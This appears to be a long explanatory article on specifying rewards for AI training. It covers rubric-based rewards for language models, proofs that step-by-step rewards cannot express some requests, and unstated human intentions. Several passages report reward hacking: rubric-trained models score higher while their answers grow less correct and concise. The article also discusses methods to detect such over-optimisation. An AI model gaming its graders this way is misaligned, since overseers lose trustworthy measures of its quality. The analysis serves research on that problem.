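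This was a small test, with four held-out tasks. The same model wrote the candidates and decided which ones matched, and no person checked its decisions. The test also assumed that the expert rubric was complete, so the figures leave out any requirements that the experts forgot.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) look for omissions without an expert rubric. Their system drafts five rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's replies from a weak model's, and then adds and removes criteria. They test the result by ranking eight replies with the generated rubric and with an expert's, then correlating the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

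| Stage | Correlation with expert ranking | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Add criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Add uncovered requirements from the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Add faults found in deliberately bad replies | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Add gaps found in a reply written to meet every criterion | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Remove misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

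The third stage splits the prompt into requirements and checks each against the rubric. It added less than one criterion on average and left the correlation unchanged, probably because the drafts already covered most of what the prompt asked for. The gains came from the next two stages, in which a reviewer model reads a reply without seeing the rubric and lists what is wrong or missing. A second round of adding and removing criteria raised the correlation to 0.428, which is still modest. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics.

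Searching the prompt cannot reveal preferences that the person left out of it. A reviewer model might add a criterion about spilling, since it is common knowledge that coffee spills, but it could not infer that this office worker's guest hates interruptions. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) counts a criterion as missing only when the prompt implies a requirement that a grader could check. A rubric can therefore pass that test and still omit something the person cares about.

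As training goes on, a rubric can also stop distinguishing a model's better replies from its worse ones. In *OPD Before RL*, one trained model produced eight replies per prompt, and all eight got full marks on 41.2% of prompts.

### What a weighted sum lets a model trade away

If reply B dropped the advice about urgent care, it would score 7 out of 10 and still beat reply A, because the minor criteria would make up for the important one. Tripling the weight on urgent care would put A ahead, with 12 points out of 16 to the shortened B's 7. The original B would still get full marks.

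*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains why training favours such trades. A model may find it hard to recognise an emergency and easy to mention clothing, yet each criterion pays a fixed amount however hard it is to meet. The proposed remedy puts related criteria into groups, each of which counts only if all its criteria hold:

$$\tilde{s}_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i$$

Each *q* is 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 otherwise, so one failure sets the whole group to 0. If urgent care and warning signs form one group and the other three criteria form another, reply A scores 6 out of 10 and the shortened B scores 4. The original B still scores 10, because no criterion forbids burying the advice. The full method therefore adds a failure clause to each group, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's credit if it applies.

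The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics in several ways. In the table below, the rubric score uses the usual HealthBench criteria, and the last column uses separate physician-written criteria for whether the reply gets the main decision right for the person asking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

| Training reward | Rubric score | Physician criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
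| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, shorter replies | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the same sentences recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the replies or changing the weights recovered almost none. The group scores are still summed, so a model can offset a low score in one group with a high score in another. Even with the full method, the trained model scored well below the untrained model on the physician criteria.

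In principle, a designer could close this structure gap and avoid trades by writing one long criterion that contains every condition, but current judges and training methods make that difficult. Rubric guides usually ask for one requirement per criterion instead. Judges also handle compound criteria badly. Mahmoud and colleagues traced 36% of wrongly credited criteria to judges that gave credit when a response met only part of the criterion. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged everything into a single group, all the replies to a prompt got the same reward about two thirds of the time, which left the model little to learn from.

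### Whether higher scores mean better answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with their stronger judge, then compared its replies with those from before training. When three frontier models could see the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

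They suspect the problem lies in what the rubrics leave out. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% went to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead, but its results support both explanations. Adding the criterion about answering the question raised the physician score from 26.0 to 34.2, rewritten groups alone raised it to 36.8, and the two together raised it to 43.1. The added criterion helped even though the judge used it mainly to detect padding.

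Neither study asked people to compare the replies, so the evidence that quality fell comes from language models' judgments. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but this comparison covered individual criteria, not which reply was better overall. Model judges can also contradict each other. On science questions in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose the trained model's answer, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answer in about 90% of the pairs it decided consistently. Both favored the trained model's writing, so rubric training doesn't always do harm.

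Other results are more favourable. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges from different model families graded answers without a rubric, and both ranked the rubric-trained systems above the one trained only on retrieval quality. The gains were small, for example from 0.637 to 0.648 on one judge's scale. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on generated rubrics, and its score on held-out HealthBench prompts rose by 20.5%. This gain is weaker evidence that the answers improved, because in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* the ordinary HealthBench score also rose while the physician score fell sharply.

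A developer can watch for this kind of failure during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias and noise. In this model, over-optimisation occurs when bias rises while true quality stays flat or falls. True quality is not observable, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades replies every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount, so it could not make one judge's scores rise while the other's fell.

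Mahmoud and colleagues also have a check that needs no second judge. They collect the policy's replies when it is shown the rubric, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those replies with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. With the weak judge, they stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the three frontier models' rubric scores peaked, although the training judge's scores kept rising. Both checks compare performance on the same rubric, so they can detect a judge that applies it badly but not a requirement that the rubric omits.

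## What a sum of step-by-step rewards cannot express

Even if a template has every symbol it needs, the detectors never fail and the translator makes no mistakes, training in most of the systems described so far still favours the policy with the highest average return. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

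Some very simple requests seem to contradict it. Say the office worker and a guest want to share two drinks, so the office worker asks for one coffee and one tea and doesn't mind who gets which. The robot stops at the office worker's desk and then at the guest's, and leaves one drink at each. Its reward for a delivery depends on the desk and the drink but on nothing earlier (a Markov reward). An engineer might give one point for coffee at the first desk and one for tea at the second. Without discounting, the totals are:

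| Office worker gets | Guest gets | Wanted? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Tea | Yes | 2 |
| Tea | Coffee | Yes | 0 |
| Coffee | Coffee | No | 1 |
| Tea | Tea | No | 1 |

One of the two wanted outcomes comes last, and no other choice of points fixes this.

### The exclusive-or proof

Abel and colleagues proved this in 2021 for two states and two actions, where the agent should take each action in exactly one state. Logicians call the pattern exclusive-or. Let 1 stand for coffee and 2 for tea, and let V₁₂ be the return for coffee at the first desk and tea at the second. Because the reward at each desk ignores what happened at the other, every return splits into two separate parts:

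$$V_{ij} = f(i) + g(j)$$

Here *f* is the contribution of the first choice and *g* that of the second, with any discounting included. It follows that

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = f(1) + g(2) + f(2) + g(1) = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

Suppose both mixed policies are optimal, with return *M*. The left side is then 2*M*, so V₁₁ and V₂₂ also add up to 2*M*. Neither can exceed *M*, the highest return available, so both equal *M*. Any reward that makes the two mixed policies optimal therefore also makes the two-coffee policy and the two-tea policy optimal.

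A sum of step-by-step rewards also cannot meet the weaker demand that each mixed policy beat both unmixed ones. That would require V₁₂ + V₂₁ to be larger than V₁₁ + V₂₂, but the two sums are equal. If the robot goes back and forth between the desks forever, *f* and *g* become longer sums and the same argument holds.

Abel and colleagues give the everyday example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A sum of step-by-step rewards cannot express this request, and the proof is short if the robot may start on any square. For "always up" and "always right" to be optimal from every start, both up and right must be optimal moves on every square. A robot that zigzags between them then makes only optimal moves, so it earns the maximum reward even though it keeps changing direction.

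Markov rewards can express rules that apply to each state separately. If every permitted action earns 0 and every other action earns −1, a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only permitted actions in every state it reaches. Markov rewards may be unable to express a rule when the right choice in one state depends on the choice made in another.

### What counts as expressing a task

Abel and colleagues consider three ways of saying what a person wants:

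- A set of acceptable policies. A reward function realises the set if every acceptable policy is optimal and no other policy is. Under a looser definition, acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- An order on policies, for example a few great ones, some good ones and some to avoid. The returns must follow the same order, and the person may leave some pairs unranked.
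- An order on trajectories, which are single runs. A person might want the robot to reach its goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to get halfway within twenty.

Markov rewards cannot express the exclusive-or case under any of the three. The strict and loose definitions of an acceptable set give different results if the office worker asks for at least one coffee. One point per coffee gives totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the three acceptable policies all beat two teas, which satisfies the loose definition. No reward can satisfy the strict definition, which requires the three to be equally good and two teas to be worse. If the three all had value *M*, two teas would also have value *M*, because V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁ − V₁₁.

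A second kind of counterexample involves states that the agent never reaches. Two policies may differ only in what the agent would do in a fire. If no fire ever happens in the environment, both policies earn the same rewards under every reward function, so rewards cannot express a preference for one over the other.

### A test for expressibility

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test that decides whether a request is expressible in a given environment. For a set of acceptable policies under the strict definition, it works like this:

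1. For each acceptable policy, work out how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's return, so the return is a linear function of the unknown rewards.
2. List the neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, and compute the same frequencies for them.
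3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every neighbour to fall short of it by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε can be positive, those rewards express the request. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

For the two drinks, the third step requires V₁₂ = V₂₁ = *M*, with V₁₁ and V₂₂ each at most *M* − ε. But V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂, so 2*M* ≤ 2*M* − 2ε, and ε cannot be positive.

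Comparing only neighbours takes much less work, because an environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight that differ from it in one state. The shortcut is valid because changing a bad policy's action in one state at a time can always make it optimal without making it worse at any step. Any such path into the acceptable set passes through a neighbour, and the neighbours are already worse than the acceptable policies, so the original policy must be worse too.

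The same fact implies that a reward can express a set of acceptable policies only if you can turn any policy in the set into any other, one change at a time, without leaving the set. "Coffee, tea" and "tea, coffee" differ at both desks, so every path between them goes through two coffees or two teas, neither of which is acceptable.

The test requires rewards that can take any value. If every reward must be 0 or 1, as in the early command parsers, the problem becomes NP-hard for orders on policies, so nobody knows an efficient method for it.

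A request can also require a different reward function in each of two environments. Suppose the robot should press button A in the first room and button B in the second. In one building, A keeps the robot where it is and B moves it to the other room, so a robot that follows the request ends up in the first room. In another building the buttons do the opposite, so the robot ends up in the second room. If the reward depends only on the room, it has to favour a different room in each building.

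Abel and colleagues ran the test on random requests to see how often they were inexpressible. They varied six things, including the number of actions, the discount factor and the size of the set, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. The default environment had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. More sets were expressible under the looser definition, and sets of very different policies were expressible least often, as we would expect from the argument about paths.

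This shows that inexpressible tasks are more than a few contrived cases. But it is weak evidence of how often people want such tasks, because people don't form intentions by picking policies at random. The test also requires a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and someone training a real robot rarely has either.

### Competing objectives, gambles and keeping options open

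Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study types of request that arise in practice. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones, because training on a realistic problem seldom finds the best policy. Making the right policy optimal is not enough for them, since a Markov reward can do that for any deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state.

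For competing objectives, they show that a Markov reward can express a combination of several rewards only if the combination is a weighted sum. Suppose the robot has one coffee to give away each morning, Ann and Ben both want it, and the request is to do as well as possible by whichever of them does worse on average. Always serving the same person leaves the other with nothing. Tossing a coin gives each of them half a coffee on average, so it should rank first. But under any weighted sum, the coin toss scores halfway between always serving Ann and always serving Ben, so it cannot beat both.

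A sum of step-by-step rewards also cannot generally express strict priorities, such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties." Under any finite weight on safety, a small enough risk is worth taking for a given gain in speed. The earlier penalty of 10 would make the robot knock rather than barge in, but a robot trained on it would still accept a tiny chance of barging in if that saved enough time.

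A sum of step-by-step rewards also cannot express some attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would take the 5. Economists usually model this preference by making each further gain count for less. If we score each outcome by the square root of its total reward, the safe policy scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66, which is half of 3.32.

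A Markov reward cannot bend returns in this way. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories alike and the discount factor is at least 0.5, Skalse and Abate prove that one return is just a stretched and shifted copy of the other:

$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a, \qquad b > 0$$

Stretching and shifting the returns never changes which gamble has the higher average. The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including ones that are impossible in a particular environment. But in a tree-shaped environment, where the current state reveals the whole path so far, a reward function can apply any nonlinear change to the returns that the designer likes.

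The last class, modal tasks, concerns what could happen as well as what does. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A robot can satisfy this without going back, and can violate it by letting a door lock behind it. For any one environment, some ordinary reward function gives the right ranking. But no single reward function works in every environment, unless the modal condition makes no real difference.

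In a known building, an engineer could list the rooms the robot cannot get back from and penalise entering them, but each new building would need a new list. Skalse and Abate argue that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people specify tasks for environments they haven't mapped. This obstacle seems less fundamental than the other two, though. If the software kept a map and exposed a variable for whether the robot can get back from its current position, reward code could use it like any other variable.

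### Seventeen ways to state an objective

If Markov rewards are too limited, a designer could switch to another way of scoring policies. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for scoring policies. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether the first formalism can express the second for each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself.

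Five of the more practical ones are incomparable, meaning that for any two of them, each can express some ranking that the other cannot.

| How it scores a policy | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine: discounted sum, with memory | One coffee and one tea | Any chance of ever entering the lab is as bad as going straight in |
| Temporal logic: probability that a formula is true | Any chance of ever entering the lab is as bad as going straight in | Coffee is best, tea second, water third |
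| Long-run average reward | The lab request, if the robot can't leave the lab again | Take the stairs the first time, then carry on as usual |
| A further function applied to the average return | Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more | Serve coffee, tea and water at least once each |
| Discounted sum plus a term for how random the choices are | Coffee always at nine or always at ten, but no coin toss | One coffee and one tea |

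Temporal logic fails to rank the three drinks because a formula is either true or false of a run, so when nothing is random, it can sort policies into at most two groups. A long-run average does not account for the stairs because a one-time event does not change the average over an endless run.

The lab request separates the first two rows because they treat small probabilities differently. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of entering the lab at each step. Over an endless run it is certain to enter eventually, so the probability that it never enters is 0, the same as for a robot that goes straight in. A discounted sum gives most of its weight to the early steps. With one point for each step outside the lab and γ = 0.9, staying out forever scores 10 and the one-in-a-million policy scores about 9.9999. More memory would not help, since every reward machine gives nearly equal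 scores to policies that are nearly the same.

An even larger group of formalisms cannot express "succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more." Let a successful run be worth *a* and a failed run *b*, where these numbers may come from any calculation over the run's whole history. A policy that always succeeds averages *a*, and one that succeeds half the time averages (*a* + *b*)/2. These two policies are equally good under the request, so *a* = (*a* + *b*)/2, which means *a* = *b*. But then a policy that always fails gets the same average, even though it should rank lower. So no method that scores each run and averages the scores can express this request. The formalism in the fourth row instead averages first, then assigns 1 if the average success rate is at least 0.5 and 0 if not.

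Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything that those below them can. The most general lets the designer rank all policies directly. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise these formalisms in general. One group near the top combines many reward functions. To get its full power, the designer may need one function for every possible transition, which means 48 functions with four states and three actions.

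The comparison covers policies that choose actions based only on the current state. For policies that remember the past, Subramani and colleagues' table still has gaps, and at least one result changes. Some formalisms near the top can no longer express everything a reward machine can.

### The conditions behind a sum of rewards

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that some of these requests are not coherent goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a person has to accept for the hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is the full sequence of observations and actions. They then state five conditions, which the drinks can illustrate:

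- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in a circle, as they did with the three cleaning robots.
- Independence: someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers a coin toss between coffee and water to a coin toss between tea and water.
- Continuity: if coffee is better than tea and tea is better than water, some lottery between coffee and water is exactly as good as tea.
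- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility in the 1940s. They guarantee that some utility function *u* gives each history a number, and that the average of these numbers ranks the lotteries correctly. The fifth condition allows that utility to be split into steps:

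$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

In other words, the utility of a step *t* followed by a history *h* is the reward for *t* plus the discounted utility of *h*. Bowling and colleagues prove that such an *r* and γ exist if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions, and a computer has checked a formal version of the theorem. The discount can differ from step to step, for example 0 at a step that ends the run. Silviu Pitis argued in 2019 that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference that people might consider rational.

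"One coffee and one tea" breaks only the fifth condition. Tea should be better than coffee for the guest if the office worker has coffee, and worse if the office worker has tea. The fifth condition allows the first delivery to shrink the difference in value between the guest's two options, but not to change which one is better.

### What memory repairs

A preference that meets the first four conditions but not the fifth always has a reward function if rewards may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the change in utility that the step brings:

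$$r(t;\,h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

When we add up these changes over a run, everything cancels except the utility at the end. For the two drinks, the first delivery earns nothing and the second earns 1 if it differs from the first. For the robot on the grid, a penalty for changing direction is enough, as long as the state includes the previous direction.

Remembering one drink or one direction takes little memory, but remembering everything takes a lot, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Reward machines are a compromise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping only as much memory as the reward requires.

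With memory, step-by-step rewards can also make a robot cautious about gambles. If the state includes the running total, the reward for each step can be the increase in the total's square root. Going from 0 to 5 then gives a reward of 2.24, while a 50% chance of going from 0 to 11 gives an expected reward of 1.66, so the robot takes the safe option. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the reward now depends on the running total, which the original state left out.

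A penalty on variance is harder to express. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between actions worth 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent's best policy is to pick the opposite of what it received, and remembering the first reward makes that policy expressible. But a heavy penalty also ranks a coin toss between a total of 0 and a total of 1 below a certain 0. No way of scoring single runs can do that, with or without memory, while still ranking a certain 1 above a certain 0, because the coin toss's expected score is halfway between the scores of the two totals.

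| Request | What it breaks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One coffee and one tea | Temporal γ-indifference | Remember the first drink |
| Always move in the same direction | Temporal γ-indifference | Remember the last direction |
| Count each further gain for less | Temporal γ-indifference | Remember the running total |
| Behave well in a fire that never happens | The assumption that only actual outcomes matter | Put some fires into the training environment |
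| Succeed at least half the time, no credit for more | Independence | None by memory within a run |
| Do well by whoever does worse on average | Independence | None by memory within a run |

The gap in the first three rows is structural, since a richer template closes it and training can still maximise an average sum. Only the last two rows show a true aggregation gap, because there the request concerns the probabilities themselves.

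### Whether the remaining requests are reasonable

Subramani and colleagues raise this doubt about their own results. If people judge policies by the lotteries those policies produce, and those judgements ought to satisfy independence and continuity, then anything more expressive than a score for each whole run may add little. Bowling and colleagues separate people's goals from their behaviour, so experiments in which people choose inconsistently don't refute the theorem.

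Independence nevertheless rules out a limit on risk, which is quite an ordinary thing to want. For example, the office worker might want coffee as fast as possible, with spills on no more than 10% of mornings.

| Policy | Average time | Spills | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 minutes | 0% | Yes |
| Fast | 3 minutes | 20% | No |
| Toss a coin between them each morning | 4 minutes | 10% | Yes |

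The office worker prefers careful to fast, because fast is over budget. Independence requires them to prefer careful to the coin toss as well, but they prefer the coin toss because it is quicker than careful and still within budget. A penalty for spills can't reproduce this ranking. If the penalty per spill is less than 10 minutes' worth of reward, fast is best, and if it is more, careful is best. At exactly 10 minutes' worth, all three policies tie.

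Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems like this one do not always fit their notion of a goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the drives of living things work as minimum requirements, because the body's variables have lethal limits. Its example is gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. Such a budget doesn't look like a mistake in reasoning, though one could say that the office worker ought to decide how bad a spill is and accept whatever follows. A designer who wants a constraint can change what training maximises by using specialised algorithms for constrained problems.

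It often also helps to change what counts as one run. If a run lasts 100 mornings instead of one, "on time at least half the time" can become a fact about a single history, and the robot gets 1 at the end if it was on time on at least 50 mornings and 0 otherwise. This requires only one counter of memory. The request changes slightly, because a robot with a 50% chance of being on time each morning would reach 50 only about 54% of the time, while one with a 60% chance would do so about 98% of the time. The robot would therefore aim higher than 50% at first, and after the fiftieth success it would get no credit for more. This may well be closer to what the office worker meant, because they experience actual mornings rather than probabilities. The worker who dislikes not knowing whether coffee comes at nine or ten could use the same method, with a penalty whenever the hour changes from one day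 to the next.

Longer runs don't help when a person has no preference to express. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness because some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable at all. It isn't clear what common scale would measure a walk on the beach against breakfast. They also question independence because of the Allais paradox, in which many people prefer a sure prize to a gamble but switch when the chance of winning either becomes small. They advise continuing to use rewards while staying aware of these conditions and open to other languages for goals.

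Being unable to compare two policies is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent will take the second policy if it comes with a small bonus, but someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to choose. Under Abel and colleagues' definition of an order on policies, a designer can leave such pairs unranked. The reward function the test produces will still give each policy a number, and training will favor whichever policy has the higher one.

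## Kinds of human intention that templates leave out

The proofs about drinks and coin tosses start from precisely stated requests. Much of what people want from a helper is vaguer or never stated. What the request is about largely determines which of the four losses is likely and how much a new symbol would help.

### Expectations nobody states

An office worker who sends a robot to a desk expects it not to smash a vase on the way, but wouldn't think to say so. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people forget to state such wishes because the room already satisfies them. There are also far more things that should stay the same than things that should change, a difficulty AI researchers call the frame problem.

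When a reward fails to penalize breaking a vase, the failure is a translation error if the template has a symbol for broken vases that the translator didn't use. Otherwise it is a vocabulary gap. Adding the symbol protects the vase, but the lamp, the carpet and the cat each need their own symbol.

A more general approach is to penalise change. *Relative reachability*, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), penalises a robot for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Breaking the vase puts every situation with an intact vase out of reach. Another method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that greatly change how well the robot could pursue a set of other reward functions. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains, an action that strongly affects the robot's ability to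 pursue many of these functions probably also affects what the person cares about.

The cost is that such penalties also apply to effects people want. Making coffee uses up the beans for good, much as a collision uses up the vase. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to infer which effects matter from the room as the robot finds it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past},\, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

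Here *s*₀ is the present state of the room and θ is a set of feature weights that its occupant might have. The method looks for the weights that make the present state most probable, then combines them with the reward for the task. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase had a one in ten chance of breaking it on each crossing. The vase would survive 30 crossings only about 4% of the time, so an intact vase is good evidence that the person has been avoiding it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the same inference from a pristine carpet beside a paved path.

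The team compared the methods in small grid worlds:

| Method | Vase on the route | Moving toy train on the route | Train needs a new battery, but the task reward omits it | Vase that nobody used to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Breaks it | Breaks it | Lets the train stop | Breaks it |
| Penalty for any change | Keeps it | Breaks it | Lets the train stop | Keeps it |
| Relative reachability | Keeps it | Keeps it | Lets the train stop | Keeps it |
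| Inference from the room | Keeps it | Keeps it | Replaces the battery | Breaks it |

The robot that was penalized for any change broke the train to keep it in one place. Inferring preferences from the state of the room failed for the last vase, because a vase that nobody passes stays whole whether or not anyone cares about it. The inference method also relied on hand-coded features, including a count of broken vases, so it can correct a reward that misstates an intention using those features, but it cannot supply a missing feature.

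Language models have learned a good deal about unstated expectations but don't apply it reliably. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on requests such as "Delete old documents to free up space", where the user presumably wants to keep active projects and files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of 205 simulated scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so this figure doesn't show how often ordinary requests go wrong. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

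### Words that are clear only in ordinary cases

"Carefully" is hard to translate even when the person says it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a similar difficulty with laws, which he called open texture. His example, which *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) applies to AI, is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers a military truck that someone wants to mount as a memorial. Words have a settled core of meaning and an uncertain edge that adding definitions doesn't remove.

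Carrying a cup "carefully" usually means carrying it slowly and keeping it level. A designer could add a symbol for tilt and penalise anything above ten degrees, which would handle most trips. But if a door swings towards the robot, the careful thing may be to tilt the cup out of the way. The reward function still gives a definite number in that case, without marking it as doubtful. Adding more symbols narrows this vocabulary gap but does not close it.

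Learning from people's choices is a bit like following legal precedent, since each comparison settles one doubtful case and guides later ones. But a choice between two videos comes without the explanation a court usually gives, so it's impossible to tell from the choice alone whether tilt, speed or noise made the difference.

A rubric can include the word "carefully", but the judge must then decide what counts as careful. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that even a clearly stated principle may not determine what to do in a particular case. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that must be helpful and is asked for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving answers. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*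 (2025) distinguishes ambiguity in how people write rules from inconsistency in how systems apply them. Better drafting helps mainly with the ambiguity.

For some words, people disagree about the core as well. *Metis AI* (2026) uses the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term "essentially contested" for concepts such as fairness, whose correct use people can legitimately dispute indefinitely. If the office worker says "Share the coffee fairly", a new symbol might measure either equal cups or who needs coffee most, and adding either version means taking a side in that dispute.

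### Other people's feelings and customs

The request about the upset guest involves a vocabulary gap, and a mood detector would narrow it. But the detector would make errors, and the robot would have to watch the guest's face or listen to their voice, which an upset person may mind more than the interruption.

Customs are easier to observe, but a description of one can easily leave out too much. The reward machine for knocking gives full reward to a robot that knocks and immediately walks in. People usually knock to ask permission, and then wait. A designer could add the symbol "somebody answered", but then the robot would never deliver coffee to an empty room, so the rule would also need a time limit. In an office where people leave their doors open to invite visitors, the robot might not need to knock.

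Edelman and colleagues also point out that applause and bowing show appreciation or respect by convention, and that a ranking of movements contains no information about this convention. A reward function can still reward a bow in the right circumstances, but someone has to list those circumstances and update the list when customs change.

### Manner and motive

Requests about manner, such as "quietly" or "gracefully", concern what happens during the run. If people can recognise these qualities on video, a designer can at least try to measure them. The problem is usually that the template has no term for the quality, and adding one requires building a way to measure it.

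Requests about motive are different. Suppose the office worker wants the robot to treat the guest gently out of regard for the guest, not because the boss is watching. When the boss is there, both motives may produce the same actions. If they do so in every possible situation, they amount to the same policy, and no reward for behaviour can favour one over the other. But if a robot would be rough when the boss is away, the designer can reward one motive over the other. To do this, the designer has to include unwatched mornings in training, and the robot must be unable to tell that someone is still scoring it.

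Whatever remains of the request after that concerns how the robot makes decisions. The templates described so far have no symbol for this, and adding one would require a way to read motives from the robot's internal workings.

### "Ask me if you are not sure"

This request seems to need a symbol for the robot's own uncertainty, which a simulator of an office doesn't contain. Ordinary rewards can sometimes do without one. Suppose there are two desks and the robot doesn't know which is the right one. A delivery to the right desk earns 1, a delivery to the wrong desk earns −1, and asking costs 0.2. Ignoring discounting, a robot that picks the right desk with probability *p* can expect

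$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

from guessing, and 0.8 from asking. It does better by asking whenever *p* is below 0.9. The designer has turned "not sure" into "less than 90% sure" by choosing the cost of a question.

Training encourages the robot to ask about a doubt only if that doubt affects the reward. If the reward function omits the laptop, asking about it lowers the reward by 0.2 with no offsetting gain, so training discourages the robot from asking.

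The robot also needs some sign that it should ask a question. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), language-model agents looked up customers in a retail system. When two records matched and the lookup returned the wrong one first, agents changed the wrong customer's account and leaked its data. Showing every match reduced both errors, but even a partly hidden list revealed the other customer's street name.

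*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle 48 computer tasks when the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. Unclear or missing goals lowered task completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear or missing constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but they lowered compliance with the intended constraints by 73.0 points. The evaluation counted constraints the agent had not been told about, so the drop in compliance reflects missing information more than disobedience.

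The researchers then estimated how much the agents' questions could help. For every run in which an agent had asked something, they substituted the same system's average result when it had full information. This recovered much of the unfinished work but left most of the violations. Agents tend to get stuck and ask when a goal is missing, but they can carry on working when a restriction is missing.

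### Aims that form while the person watches

People's feedback can change even when the behaviour in front of them stays the same. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds, the dog followed a bad, an alright or a good route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the alright route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. The workers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

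| The dog's earlier route | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Alright: avoids green, but takes longer | −18.3 |
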